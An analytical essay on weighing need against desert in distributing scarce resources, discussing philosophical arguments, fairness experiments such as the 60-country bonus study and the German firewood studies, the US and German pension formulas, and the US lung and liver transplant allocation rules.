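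The main objection is that many small needs can outweigh a serious one. Suppose a kidney transplant lowers a patient's need score from 100 to 50, which counts as 50 × 100 = 5,000, and curing a headache lowers a score from 1 to 0, which counts as 1. Then 5,001 cured headaches outweigh the transplant. Crisp's answer is to exclude trivial needs until the serious ones have been dealt with, but he admits that the key question is where to put the threshold. The principle can also treat people with equal needs unequally, because if two people have the same injury, it favours the one whose treatment costs less.

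Hassoun's effectiveness principle ranks policies by how much weighted need they relieve and again by how many people they help, then combines the two rankings. She argues that institutions owe respect to each person separately, so the number of people helped matters in itself. Miller replies that an official can respect everyone by considering all their claims properly, even if some people then get nothing. Counting people also makes the headache problem worse, and the count depends on what "help" means. If any improvement is enough, giving Omar one kilocalorie counts as helping him. If it means meeting a need in full, the count favours giving Omar 500 and Ines 100, although Ines is hungrier. Hassoun leaves the balance between the two rankings open and defends this as humility, but an agency that wants to rank applicants by computer has to set that balance numerically.

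### When the sickest patient gains least

In disaster triage, medical teams may pass over the most badly injured people to treat those they can save. Herlitz (2016), in *Indeterminacy and the principle of need*, argues that any reasonable measure of health need must include both how ill a person is and how much treatment would help. In his example, Anna has a spinal injury that will paralyse her from the waist down if untreated, but with treatment she will recover fully. Ben has severe schizophrenia, which prevents him from working and makes relationships very hard, and treatment would help him only slightly. Herlitz gives Anna a health shortfall of 20 and a possible gain of 20, and Ben a shortfall of 50 and a possible gain of 5.

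If a hospital can treat only one of them, strict priority selects Ben because he is worse off. Equalising outcomes also selects him, since treating Anna would leave the two further apart. Minimising total need selects Anna, as does weighted priority if the hospital multiplies each patient's gain by their shortfall (20 × 20 = 400 for Anna, 5 × 50 = 250 for Ben). But if the hospital squares the shortfall to give more weight to severity, weighted priority selects Ben by 12,500 to 8,000. The principle that worse-off people should have priority does not determine which weighting is right. Respect for persons does not settle the question either. Hassoun appeals to it to support helping more people, while Symons (2019), in *Meeting needs and respecting persons*, appeals to it to support treating the most serious and urgent needs.

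Differences in urgency sometimes remove the conflict. If Anna must have her operation tonight and Ben's treatment can safely wait a month, the hospital can treat her now and him later. This works only if the shortage of staff or beds is temporary. If the hospital is still short next month, new urgent cases will keep arriving and Ben will keep waiting.

Herlitz thinks that in some cases there is no fact about whose need is greater. In one example, a formula for need adds a patient's shortfall to twice the possible gain, and it gives a score of 60 to both Anna, who has a paralysing injury, and Ben, who has schizophrenia. Charles has the same injury as Anna and also a bruised shoulder, which raises his shortfall from 20 to 20.00001. The formula therefore ranks him above Ben, but a bruise cannot plausibly decide whether a paralysing injury creates greater need than schizophrenia.

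Herlitz considers three ways to handle such cases and finds none satisfactory. A hospital could keep the formula anyway, which would be unfair to patients like Ben whenever it ranked them lower on such a basis. It could leave close cases to doctors, but then a patient's priority might depend on who was on duty. Or it could break ties by another value, such as total welfare, but that can produce a circle in which Anna beats Ben on welfare, Ben beats Charles on welfare, and Charles beats Anna on need. A lottery between close cases would at least avoid consistently disadvantaging any group of patients, though someone would still have to decide which cases count as close.

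### Elastic, paternalistic or bottomless?

Critics of need as a principle say that needs expand with people's expectations. Central heating and refrigerators were once luxuries, so perhaps, they argue, a need is only a desire that society has come to expect people to satisfy. The distinction between needs and satisfiers answers part of this objection, since people have always needed to keep warm and only the means have changed. David Braybrooke counts something as a basic need if a person without it could not function as a citizen, parent, householder or worker, and he sets aside needs that arise only from a particular project. His test would probably include an internet connection for a jobseeker but not a faster one for gaming. Some cases would remain borderline, but an office can publish a list of what it counts as a need and revise it openly.

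Critics call distribution by need paternalistic because officials decide what is good for people. James Griffin imagines scholars who would rather have a bigger library than exercise equipment. The equipment meets a need for health and the library only satisfies a desire, yet it seems odd to insist on the equipment. Defenders of need reply that people in need can help decide what counts as a need and how to meet it. An office can also use need to set the size of a payment and let the claimant choose how to spend it. That reply works well for cash benefits but is weaker for surgery or home care, where the provider has to decide what to supply.

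The most serious worry is that needs have no limit. Braybrooke wanted social policy to put needs first, but keeping very sick people alive with costly technology could use up the resources for everything else. Timmer argues that improvements beyond adequate health carry little weight, if any, as a matter of justice. This limits what healthy people can demand, but not spending on a patient who will remain far below adequate health whatever doctors do. MacIntosh has a better answer for that patient. *The Mutual Limitation of Needs as Bases of Moral Entitlements* suggests that people's legitimate needs limit one another's entitlements much as rights do. A patient's need for another month of intensive care is real, but so are the needs of those whose treatment it would displace. If we accept this, we can no longer treat a need as automatically overriding everything else, and we again face the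 problem of ranking needs.

### Needs that people bring on themselves

Two neighbours have no money for heating. A burglar took one man's savings, and the other lost his at a casino. A luck egalitarian would compensate only the man who was robbed. One could justify this difference by saying that the gambler's need is weaker, or that their needs are equal but the gambler deserves less help because of his conduct.

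The second description is more accurate. Frankfurt, Wiggins and Miller all define need by the harm a person faces, and an unheated room will make both men equally ill. Even Frankfurt's test depends on what a person can control now, and the gambler cannot recover the money he lost. If he still had savings and refused to spend them, he would not need a grant. The risk that he will gamble the grant away also matters, but it affects how much good the money would do, not how much he needs it, and the office can deal with it by paying the energy company directly.

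Whether the office calls the gambler less needy or less deserving than his neighbour affects what he receives. If he needed less, the office would have a reason to give him less even when it had enough for both men. If their needs are equal, giving him less when there is enough for both would require showing that he deserves to be cold because he lost money at a casino, which is hard to believe. His gambling is a more plausible reason to help his neighbour first when only one grant is left. An office that deducts points for fault from a single need score hides this judgement, because a low score could mean either a mild need or a severe one with points taken off for fault. If it records need and fault separately, the gambler can dispute the finding of fault without having to prove again that he is cold.

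## What surveys and experiments show about public views

The gambler and his neighbour are invented, but researchers have put similar cases to large numbers of people. Some ask respondents what they think of taxes and benefits. Others infer people's principles from how they divide money or goods between two strangers. A survey respondent can agree both that hard work deserves a reward and that nobody should be cold, but someone dividing a limited supply of firewood must decide how much each consideration counts.

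### Luck and merit in sixty countries

The largest experiment of this kind had more than 65,000 participants in 60 countries. Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Across the World*, first reported it in a working paper, and *The Quarterly Journal of Economics* published the study in September 2026. The data are older than that, since the fieldwork took place in 2018, according to Science Norway's *Which inequalities do people think are okay?*

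Il Sole 24 Ore's *A global geography of justice* describes the procedure. Two workers did a small job on an online platform, and one of them received a $6 bonus. A participant then decided, as an outsider, how to divide the bonus. She could leave it all with that worker, split it $4.50 to $1.50, or give each worker $3. The workers actually received the amounts she chose.

Each participant saw one of three versions. In the luck version, a lottery decided who got the bonus, and in the merit version, the bonus went to the more productive worker. The efficiency version also used a lottery, but half of any money the participant moved was lost, so an equal split left the workers with only $2 each. The researchers measured the remaining inequality with the Gini coefficient, which here runs from 0, when both workers have the same amount, to 1, when one has everything.

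| Version | What decided the bonus | Loss when money is moved | Average inequality left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luck | Lottery | None | 0.366 |
| Merit | Productivity | None | 0.678 |
| Efficiency | Lottery | Half | 0.417 |

On average, the lucky worker kept about $4.10 of the $6, and the productive worker about $5.03. Participants therefore left 85% more inequality in place when it reflected merit rather than luck, but only 14% more when correcting it was wasteful. The 85% is a change in the inequality measure, not the share of people who supported unequal pay (Mercer 2026, *Merit or luck?*). These participants cared much more about how the inequality had come about than about efficiency, although economists often describe redistribution as a trade-off between equality and efficiency. The experiment tested only one kind of inefficiency, and did not test what people would accept if redistribution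 discouraged work.

Almås and colleagues distinguish three fairness views. Meritocrats accept inequality that reflects performance but not luck, libertarians accept both, and egalitarians accept neither. Because each participant saw only one version, the researchers could not classify individuals, so they estimated the share of people holding each view by comparing groups. They estimated the egalitarian share from the people who split the money equally in the merit version and the libertarian share from those who accepted inequality in the luck version, and they counted the remainder as meritocrats.

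Published accounts disagree about the results. *The world's inequality paradox* (Rutar, 2026), describing the journal article, gives 37% meritocrats, 37% libertarians and 27% egalitarians (the total is 101% because of rounding). Il Sole 24 Ore, describing the working paper, reported about 50% meritocrats, 30% egalitarians and just under 20% libertarians. Rutar's figures are more credible. If fewer than a fifth of people accepted any inequality due to luck, average inequality in the luck version could not have exceeded 0.2, but it was 0.366.

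The shares of meritocrats and libertarians vary greatly between countries. Rutar reports that 70% of Canadians, 68% of Australians and 65% of Italians are meritocrats, while 71% of people in China, 64% in Vietnam and 63% in Uganda are libertarians. Norwegians were the least willing to accept inequality caused by luck.

The Chinese figure needs some caution, because a participant who dislikes interfering in other people's affairs will leave the $6 where it is and look like a libertarian, whatever she thinks is fair. Belguise, Huang and Mo (2024) raise this possibility about China in *Non-meritocrats or choice-reluctant meritocrats?*. Survey evidence also seems at odds with a libertarian reading. In the research described in NHH's *Inequality acceptance in China*, Chinese respondents considered hard work and talent much fairer sources of inequality than luck, and they supported government redistribution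 about as strongly as Germans did. Bertil Tungodden, one of the economists behind the 60-country experiment, told Science Norway that "luck" may not mean the same thing everywhere, since in some cultures everything that happens has a meaning.

A more basic limitation for benefit policy is that the experiment varies luck and merit but not need. Participants did not learn whether either worker was ill, had children or could pay the rent. Someone who left all $6 with the lottery winner might still want the state to feed the loser if he was hungry. The meritocratic view is close to desert, but none of the three views corresponds to need, so the shares do not measure how many people would put desert before need in a welfare system.

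### Sharing firewood

A smaller German experiment did vary need. *Need, Equity, and Accountability* (Bauer, Meyer and colleagues, 2020; journal version 2022) asked 200 adults to divide firewood between two people with little money and no other source of heat. Both had enough logs to survive the winter but needed more to avoid feeling cold. The two had common German surnames and are called Wolf and Koch here.

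Participants read about Wolf and Koch. Wolf needs a warmer room because she has a metabolic disease. Some participants read that she was born with it, and others that she got it because she continued to smoke heavily against her doctor's advice. In one case, Wolf and Koch have each chopped 1,000 logs, but Wolf needs 1,400 and Koch needs 800. Together they are 200 logs short, so at least one of them will be cold.

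The table compares what participants did with some of the rules they could have followed. Their average divisions are estimates from the researchers' regression.

| Division | Wolf gets | Koch gets | Wolf's position | Koch's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| According to logs chopped | 1,000 | 1,000 | 400 short | 200 spare |
| Participants, disease caused by smoking | 1,079 | 921 | 321 short | 121 spare |
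| Participants, inborn disease | 1,136 | 864 | 264 short | 64 spare |
| In proportion to need | 1,273 | 727 | 127 short | 73 short |
| Equal shortfalls | 1,300 | 700 | 100 short | 100 short |

Participants only partly compensated Wolf for her greater need. Even when she was born with the disease, they gave her a share about halfway between a division by work and a division in proportion to need. They also left Koch with more wood than he needed while Wolf was still cold, which no rule based purely on need would allow. If she had smoked, they gave her 57 fewer logs, but still more than she had chopped.

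Across the five cases in which the two had done equal work, Wolf received 58% of the wood on average if her disease was inborn and 53% if she had caused it. Being responsible for her need therefore reduced the extra wood she received, beyond half, by about three-fifths.

In another set of cases, Wolf and Koch needed the same amount of wood, but her illness had made her less productive, and on average she chopped 28% of it. Participants gave her 46% if the disease was inborn and 39% if smoking had caused it. The researchers describe this as a punishment for low productivity because she got less than half. Her share looks more generous when compared with her contribution, since even when smoking had caused the disease, she received 11 percentage points more than she had chopped.

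In one case, Wolf has chopped 800 logs and Koch 1,400, and each needs 1,000, so together they have 200 more than they need. The regression implies that participants gave Wolf an average of about 1,035 logs if she was born with the disease but about 934 if she had smoked. They gave the smoker slightly less than she needed, even though they could have met her need without leaving Koch short. Few philosophers would defend that result, except perhaps a very strict luck egalitarian or someone who thinks Koch owns the wood he chopped.

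Bauer and Romann, in *Equal Deeds, Different Needs*, repeated the experiment with 400 Germans. Again, the needier person got more than half of the wood, and got less if she was responsible for her condition. But responsibility now reduced her share by only 1.7 percentage points, less than a fifth of the amount she got above half. One possible reason is that each participant now saw both versions of the story instead of only one. Someone who has just given 590 logs to a person with an inborn disease may hesitate to give many fewer to a smoker with the same need.

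The new experiment also gave a better measure of how strongly people respond to need. In the first one, Wolf's share of the total need was largest when wood was plentiful, such as when she needed 600 logs, Koch needed 100 and there were 2,000 to share. Both would be warm under almost any division, so participants had little reason to favour her. Bauer and Romann kept the total need fixed and varied her share of it. For each extra percentage point of the total need, participants gave her 0.44 percentage points more of the wood, about four times the effect of an inborn disease in the first experiment.

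The logs are imaginary, and people might be less generous with real ones. Hufe and Weishaar's *Just Cheap Talk?* (2025) is somewhat reassuring, because it found nearly identical fairness preferences whether or not participants' choices had real consequences. The quality of the answers is a bigger worry. In the first experiment, the researchers excluded 203 people who failed comprehension questions, but a vote would include such people.

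### Five reasons for thinking that someone should get help

Researchers who study attitudes to welfare call decisions like these deservingness judgements, a term that covers need as well as desert. In 2000, the sociologist Wim van Oorschot grouped the reasons behind such judgements into five criteria, which later researchers gave the acronym CARIN:

- Control: people get less support if they are responsible for their need.
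- Attitude: they get more if they seem grateful and cooperative.
- Reciprocity: they get more if they have contributed before or may do so later.
- Identity: they get more if respondents see them as belonging to their own group.
- Need: they get more if their need is greater.

Reciprocity is closest to desert based on contributions, and control concerns whether people are responsible for their need. Gratitude is a strange basis for deciding who gets food, and identity has no obvious connection with either desert or need.

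The criteria also overlap. Suppose support for an unemployed man falls when respondents learn that he has stopped applying for jobs. They may think that he could escape his need if he tried, that he is uncooperative, or that he is giving nothing back. Those are three different criteria, and the fall in support does not show which one respondents used. Carlo Knotz and colleagues argued in 2022 that ambiguous definitions had led researchers to measure the same criterion in different ways, which made their results hard to compare. They proposed clearer definitions and tested them in experiments with invented claimants.

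If people object to the man because they believe he could easily find work, evidence that there are no jobs nearby ought to change their minds, but it won't if they object because he seems ungrateful.

### Three sources of disagreement

Two voters who disagree about whether an unemployed man should keep his benefit may give different weights to need and desert. They may agree on the weights but have different beliefs about why he is out of work. Or one may see him as a member of the community and the other as an outsider.

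Experiments isolate the weights people give to desert and need well, because researchers tell everyone the cause of the inequality. If a Norwegian and a Vietnamese participant both know that a lottery decided the bonus, they cannot be disagreeing about whether the winner worked harder. The weights seem to be connected with politics. In American research by Skitka and Tetlock that Bauer and colleagues review, conservatives favoured withholding public assistance from people who were responsible for their predicament, while liberals tended to help everyone. The German evidence fits this pattern only partly, since participants on the right gave Wolf less when she had chopped less wood, but not when she had chopped as much as Koch and needed more.

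Fairness views also predict opinions about actual policy. Harrs and Sterba (2025), in *Fairness and Support for Redistribution*, combined experimental games with large surveys in the United States and five European countries. They found that people whose choices in the games were egalitarian, libertarian or meritocratic differed greatly in their support for tax and transfer policies.

Harrs and Sterba also find that whether a person thinks success reflects merit strongly predicts policy support among meritocrats, but less so among everyone else. This makes sense because a meritocrat needs to know where inequality comes from before deciding whether to object to it, whereas a consistent egalitarian objects anyway. The 60-country study found that people worldwide believe luck shapes inequality more than merit does. In *Why do we disagree about economic inequality?* (Folkestad, 2026), Cappelen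 and Tungodden, who co-wrote that study, discuss why people who share the ideal of merit can still disagree strongly about how much inequality to accept.

Some political scientists go further and argue that nearly everyone accepts the same basic norms, such as giving greater rewards to people who cooperate, and that people disagree only about how often others break them. The experiments count against this, at least as a complete explanation, because Chinese and Norwegian participants divided the same $6 very differently even though the researchers had told them exactly why one worker had it. Beliefs may still explain much of the disagreement within one country. Most of this evidence is also about why incomes differ, and a person can attribute wealth to luck but still blame the poor for their poverty.

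People also disagree about how much to favour members of their own group. Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden (2025), in *Universalism*, surveyed 64,000 people in 60 countries about how their altruism depends on their relationship to the person they are helping. Universalists treat strangers and people close to them much alike, while others strongly favour their own group. They found that universalism varies with age and religiosity and predicts many left-wing political views, although the link with political views differs across cultures. Two voters who both want to distribute benefits according to need may therefore still disagree about whether a recent immigrant's need should count as much as a neighbour's.

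A survey that asks only whether the unemployed man should keep his benefit combines all three kinds of disagreement, and each needs a different response. Labour market data can correct a false belief about how many jobs there are, but it cannot settle how much his need should count against his work record. Laws on residence and citizenship usually determine membership, and an official who applies them should not reduce benefits for applicants who seem foreign. Software designed to match the survey answers would reproduce the respondents' factual mistakes and prejudices along with their principles.

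### One principle or a mixture?

The three labels in the 60-country study do not show that each person consistently applies one principle, and the firewood averages do not show that everyone compromises between work and need. When Wolf has an inborn disease, participants give her about 1,136 logs on average. That average could arise if every participant gave her 1,136, or if half of them divided the wood according to work, giving her 1,000, and the other half divided it in proportion to need, giving her 1,273.

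Individuals often seem to combine principles of fairness. Hufe and Weishaar found that most respondents take positions between strict egalitarianism and strict libertarianism. They also found that these preferences are stable over time, so the intermediate answers are probably not just guesses. Their work does not measure how people weigh need against desert, though, and someone with an intermediate view on one question may have an extreme view on the other.

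Kittel, Neuhofer and Schwaninger (2020) ran an experiment in which each person needed a certain minimum. Many participants made sure that others reached it, but they did so less often as the minimum rose, and distinctly less often once someone needed more than an equal share. They seem to have treated need as a good reason for an equal share and a weaker reason for anything above it. In earlier experiments by Frohlich and Oppenheimer, which Bauer and colleagues also review, groups had to agree on a principle for distributing income. They overwhelmingly chose to maximize average income while guaranteeing everyone a minimum.

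Most people probably combine the principles. They want everyone to have some minimum, they think work should count for something, and they give less help, but still some, to people who caused their own need. A rule that ignored either need or contributions entirely would conflict with most of these findings. But this agreement is too loose to settle many real cases, since two voters who both take responsibility into account might disagree about whether to reduce a smoker's share by 1% or by 40%.

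### What opinion can show about justice

Public opinion is most directly evidence of what people will accept. A government that wants its pension rules to last has good reason to know that most voters think contributions should count. Even here the evidence has limits. The 60-country study found that fairness views are linked to how much governments redistribute, but Mercer notes that this does not establish that the views caused the policies. People may also come to accept the system they already live under, and their opinions can change. Fry's *Americans’ Views of Economic Inequality, Its Causes and Who Should Fix It* (2026) reports that, among Americans who see too much inequality, the share who say fixing it requires completely rebuilding the economic system has grown since 2019.

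It is more controversial whether public opinion is also evidence of what is just. Miller uses empirical research alongside philosophical analysis to work out what role need should play in a theory of justice. There is a good case for this. Philosophers test their theories against judgements about particular cases, such as that an ambulance crew should not leave a careless driver to die. If those judgements count as evidence, it is hard to see why only philosophers' judgements should. Philosophers are few, have similar educations and often have a theory to defend, so a few hundred German participants with no stake in how the firewood is divided might notice something philosophers have missed.

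An obvious objection to Miller's approach is that most people can be wrong. In one study of how people allocate salaries, respondents gave most weight to occupation and dedication and some weight to need, such as having dependent children, but they also discriminated against women and ethnic minority men. This does not show that justice requires paying women less. Defenders of Miller's approach can reply that they mean considered judgements, and that people would withdraw a judgement if they noticed it was discriminatory. This reply is reasonable, but it requires someone to decide which survey answers are considered and which are prejudiced, and that cannot be determined from the survey itself.

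Bauer and Romann's study suggests that how people divide resources may not reflect their considered views. They told some participants that two people needed wood to survive the winter and others that the two needed it to heat their art studios. The first group gave the needier person 57.9% of the wood, and the second gave 57.8%. Yet when all participants later rated the importance of different needs from 1 to 7, survival scored 6.4 and autonomy, the need represented by the studio, scored 3.8. The researchers suspect that the long descriptions did not make the difference noticeable enough. If so, the later ratings are better evidence of what participants believe, because participants considered both needs when giving them.

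National differences also make it hard to infer what is just from majority views. If majority opinion in Norway shows that inequality due to luck is unjust, majority behaviour in China seems to show that it isn't. Both majorities could be right about their own countries if justice depends on a society's shared understandings. Someone who thinks justice is the same everywhere has to say that one of them is mistaken, and needs an argument other than the number of people on each side.

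A finding deserves more weight as evidence about justice when the participants are impartial and understand the facts, and when the result persists after researchers change how they ask the question. The finding that need still counts when people have caused it themselves meets these criteria fairly well. It appeared in both firewood experiments, among people with nothing to gain, and it agrees with the common view that a careless driver should still get an ambulance. The size of the penalty for causing one's own need meets them poorly, since it was 4.7 percentage points in the first experiment and 1.7 in the second. An agency could reasonably cite this research against a rule that refuses all help to people who are at fault, but not to justify the exact number of points its software takes off a smoker's score.

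## Combining desert and need in one formula: pensions and transplant lists

Some institutions have had to put exact numbers on desert and need anyway. Das (2022), in *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources*, recommends that designers of allocation software study how societies have set the goals of allocation schemes over time. Pensions and transplant lists are good first cases because their formulas are public and anyone can check what they do.

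### Two American pensions

US Social Security pays retired workers according to their past earnings. It adjusts each year's earnings for the growth of wages, takes the best 35 years and works out a monthly average. According to the Social Security Administration's *Automatic Determinations*, the basic pension for someone who becomes eligible in 2026 is 90% of the first $1,286 of that average, 32% of the part between $1,286 and $7,749, and 15% of anything above. (For people who become eligible in 2027, the thresholds are $1,340 and $8,077.)

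Suppose Dana averaged $2,000 a month and Luis averaged $8,000.

- Dana: 0.90 × 1,286 + 0.32 × 714 = $1,385.88
- Luis: 0.90 × 1,286 + 0.32 × 6,463 + 0.15 × 251 = $3,263.21

If both claim at the normal retirement age, Dana gets $1,385.80 and Luis gets $3,263.20, rounded down to the nearest ten cents. Luis earned four times as much as Dana, but his pension is only about 2.4 times hers. The formula replaces 69% of her earnings and 41% of his.

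The Congressional Research Service's *Social Security* (2026) calls these two features individual equity and progressivity. Individual equity means that people who earned more and paid more payroll tax get larger pensions, which is close to desert based on contributions. Progressivity means that low earners' pensions replace a larger share of their earnings, which moves the formula towards need. We can estimate how far by considering two other ways to split the $4,649 that Dana and Luis receive between them. Dana would get $930 if the split were proportional to earnings and $2,324.50 if it were equal. Her actual pension is about a third of the way from the first figure to the second.

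But low past earnings are only a rough sign of need. A woman who earned $2,000 a month for 35 years has the same average as a man who earned $7,000 a month for ten years and then stopped work, because the formula counts his other 25 years as zeros. Both get $1,385.80 a month. The formula would replace 69% of his average even if he stopped because he inherited a fortune. It also gives her no credit for working three and a half times as long.

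### Germany's supplement for long careers

Germany's basic pension supplement, which began in 2021, does distinguish between these two people. It goes to pensioners with low earnings and at least 33 years of paid work, child-raising or care. Years on unemployment benefit do not count, so the rule depends on a judgement about which kinds of life have earned the extra money.

The ordinary German pension gives a worker one point for each year at the average wage. Someone who earned half the average for 35 years has 17.5 points. The supplement raises her 0.5 points a year to a ceiling of 0.8, then cuts the increase by an eighth, adding 0.3 × 0.875 × 35, or about 9.2 points. Someone with the same wage and 32 years of work has 16 points and gets no supplement. The three extra years therefore add nearly 11 points, of which 1.5 come from the work itself. In this case, a missing register entry like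 the cleaner's would greatly reduce a worker's pension.

The pension insurer checks a person's income only after this test of their record. In 2021, a single pensioner with up to €1,250 a month kept the whole supplement. The insurer deducted from the supplement 60% of any income between €1,250 and €1,600 and all income above that, so a pensioner with €1,450 lost €120. The thresholds have risen since. Nobody has to apply, because the insurer's computers get most of the income figures from the tax authorities. This spares pensioners the embarrassment of asking for help, but the tax data are usually about two years old, and the test ignores savings and homes. A pensioner with €300,000 in a current account and a small income can receive the full supplement, while one who worked for 32 years and has nothing must apply for social assistance.

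Desert and need therefore both affect every dollar under the American formula, while Germany applies them in sequence. A pensioner there qualifies for the supplement through a long record, and income then determines how much of it the pensioner keeps.

### What earns points for a lung

American hospitals cannot give every patient a smaller share of a lung, so they have to put patients in order. When a donor's lungs become available, a computer gives each compatible candidate a score of up to 100. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) sets out the weights that took effect in May 2026. (OPTN is the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which runs the national waiting lists.)

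| Part of the score | Maximum points | Who gets the most | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival on the waiting list | 23.61 | Patients likely to die soonest without a transplant | Urgent need |
| Survival after transplant | 23.61 | Patients likely to live longest in the next five years | Benefit |
| Blood type | 4.72 | Patients with few compatible donors | Equal access |
| Immune sensitivity | 4.72 | Patients whose antibodies rule out many donors | Equal access |
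| Height | 4.72 | Patients whom few donors' lungs would fit | Equal access |
| Childhood | 18.89 | Anyone who joined the list before 18 | Priority for the young |
| Past living donation | 4.72 | Anyone who once donated an organ | Discussed below |
| Distance | 15.00 | Patients near the donor hospital | Efficiency |

Need counts for more than the first row shows, because the access points help people who would otherwise wait longest for biological reasons. But a score based only on urgency would leave out the second row, which can put a healthier patient ahead of a dying one. Both survival rows are predictions calculated from facts such as age, diagnosis and how far a patient can walk in six minutes.

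The scale within each row matters as well as its weight. If a patient is likely to live *d* days of the next year without a transplant, her urgency points are 23.61 × (25^(1 − *d*/365) − 1) / 24. She gets 17.9 points with 30 days and 4.0 with 180. A straight-line scale with the same maximum would give her 12.0 at 180 days. Miller and Alcorn (2021), in *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs*, explain the curve on grounds of fairness. They say a patient who can wait four days loses a quarter of her chances each day, while one who can wait a hundred days loses 1%. Survival after transplant has a straight-line scale because the committee that designed the score held that every day of life counts equally toward total benefit.

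The credit for past donors is the part closest to desert. A candidate gets all 4.72 points or none, and her doctor has to report who received her organ, the recipient's hospital and the date of the operation. Under the formulas above, one more year of expected life after the transplant adds exactly the same number of points. The credit also gives a past donor who is likely to live 180 days without new lungs the same score as an otherwise identical non-donor who is likely to live only about 105 days.

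Miller and Alcorn give the credit's ethical basis as making the donor whole and protecting patients, and they add that it may encourage others to donate. Officially, it is not a reward. Because federal law requires medical criteria, the committee argued that a living donor has been a surgical patient, unlike someone who gives money to transplant research or signs up to donate after death. This doesn't fully explain the credit, because a woman who gave her brother a kidney gets the points even if her lung disease has nothing to do with the operation. If the operation did make her lung disease more urgent, the committee believed the waiting-list measure would already reflect that. Encouraging donors is a separate and good reason, but it would no longer apply if the credit turned out to have no effect on donations. I suspect few people would want to take her points away even then, which suggests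 they think she deserves them.

### How the committee chose the weights

The committee began by working out how much each factor had implicitly counted under the old policy. That policy first sorted patients into groups, largely by whether they were within 250 nautical miles of the donor. Miller and Alcorn report that this in effect gave distance 81% of the weight and medical priority 10%, although nobody had chosen those figures.

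Next, 196 people, including patients and transplant professionals, compared the factors two at a time. The network recruited them through its website, meetings and emails, so they were not a sample of the public. They gave distance about 10% of the weight, each kind of survival about a quarter, children about 20% and past donors about 12%, which differed greatly from the old policy. The committee then simulated several sets of weights, and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used machine learning to find where more weight stopped helping. Above 20%, for example, extra weight for children barely raised their transplant rate.

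After the modelling, the committee still had to choose how to weigh survival on the waiting list against survival after transplant. With distance weighted at 10%, equal weights for the two cut simulated waiting-list deaths from 435 to 260. Giving waiting-list survival twice the weight cut them to 231, but slightly more recipients then died within two years. The committee chose equal weights because they saved the most lives overall. Someone who cared only about the most urgent need would have chosen the double weight on the same evidence.

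The committee also gave past donors 5% instead of the 12% that participants had favoured, partly because past donors very rarely need lungs. Their rarity is a weak reason for a low weight. If the network shrinks all the other weights in proportion, patients who have never donated stay in the same order, so a larger credit can disadvantage them only when a past donor is on the list. The committee also gave a better reason, which is that urgency caused by the donation already counts elsewhere.

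The weights changed again in 2026, after federal officials found that more lungs were going to patients out of their proper order. OPTN's board used an emergency resolution to raise the weight on distance from 10% to 15%, hoping that simpler logistics would improve compliance. It cut every other weight by the same proportion. A past donor's credit, now 4.72 points, is still worth a fifth of the maximum for urgency, but both count for less relative to distance. A patient 400 nautical miles from the donor gets 12.75 of the 15 distance points and one 1,000 nautical miles away gets 3.75, a gap almost twice as large as the credit for having donated an organ.

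The International Society for Heart and Lung Transplantation (ISHLT, 2026) strongly opposes the change. It points out that the lung committee had voted unanimously to leave the weights alone, that the network had not finished the modelling the committee requested, and that out-of-order transplants had already fallen back to their earlier level. It fears that patients with blood type O and highly sensitised patients will lose the most. *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026), a review of early results under the composite score, found higher transplant rates and fewer deaths on the waiting list, but these two groups still had poorer access. The new weights expire twelve months after they took effect unless the board adopts them permanently.

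### Livers and alcohol

The lung score adds points for a patient's past admirable act. People have long disputed whether liver transplant lists should also take priority away for blameworthy conduct. In 1991, the physicians Alvin Moss and Mark Siegler argued that patients with alcohol-related liver failure should have lower priority than those who fell ill through no fault of their own. They held patients responsible for failing to get treatment for their alcoholism, not for being alcoholics. They also worried that people would stop donating organs if many went to drinkers.

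Much of the public seems to agree with their conclusion. In an experiment that Peter Ubel and colleagues published in 2001, prospective jurors divided 100 organs between two groups of 100 patients. On average, they gave about a third of the organs to the group with a history of drinking or smoking and a worse outlook after transplant. The worse outlook may explain part of this gap, but responsibility mattered too, because the jurors gave that group fewer organs when the habit had caused the organ failure than when it had only worsened the outlook.

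In an earlier experiment by Ubel, Jonathan Baron and David Asch, participants gave fewer donor hearts to people who injected drugs than to smokers, and fewer to smokers than to people who ate fatty food against medical advice. They did so whether or not the habit had caused the heart failure. If responsibility were the whole explanation, the three habits should have counted about equally when each had caused the disease, and much less when none had. The researchers concluded that many people regard some patients as less worthy. A transplant list based on these answers would therefore penalise patients for unpopular habits, even when those habits had not caused their illness.

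Doctors who oppose a penalty reply that patients with alcohol-related disease generally survive about as long after a transplant as other recipients. They also describe alcohol use disorder as an illness with a large inherited component. Many hospitals used to require six months without alcohol before listing a patient, partly to test whether she would relapse, but patients with severe alcoholic hepatitis often die within six months. Philippe Mathurin and colleagues reported in 2011 on 26 such patients who received early transplants in France and Belgium. Six months later, 77% were alive, compared with 23% of similar patients without a transplant. Three of the 26 eventually returned to drinking. The hospitals had chosen patients with supportive families and few other illnesses, so the results may not hold for everyone, but they are evidence against a fixed six-month wait.

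This reply defeats the argument that livers are wasted on drinkers, but not Moss and Siegler's argument about fairness, which would apply even if both groups lived equally long. There are two better answers to the fairness argument. A hospital can check when someone donated a kidney, but it can hardly measure how free a patient was to seek treatment twenty years ago. A hospital that penalised drinking would also have to explain why it didn't penalise the overeating that contributes to many cases of fatty liver disease.

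American practice mostly keeps fault out of the ranking. The score that ranks most adults waiting for a liver uses blood tests and sex, not the cause of the disease. But each hospital decides whom to put on the list, and a hospital that requires abstinence can exclude a patient who would have ranked first.

### Two grants and four claimants

An office with two grants and four claimants faces the same choices on a smaller scale. Suppose it scores each claimant from 0 to 100 for need and for past contributions. A scores 90 for need and 20 for contributions, B 70 and 60, C 50 and 90, and D 80 and 40.

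| Method | A | B | C | D | Grants go to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Need 70%, contributions 30% | 69 | 67 | 62 | 68 | A and D |
| Need 65%, contributions 35% | 65.5 | 66.5 | 64 | 66 | B and D |
| Need 60%, contributions 40% | 62 | 66 | 66 | 64 | B and C |
| Need of at least 60, then contributions | 20 | 60 | Excluded | 40 | B and D |
| One grant for each principle | First on need | None | First on contributions | None | A and C |

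All three weighted sums give need the largest weight, but A, the neediest person, gets a grant under only one of them. The people who get grants change when the weight on need crosses about 67%, and again when it crosses 62.5%. Few committees could say with confidence which side of those thresholds is just, and the survey evidence is far too coarse to help.

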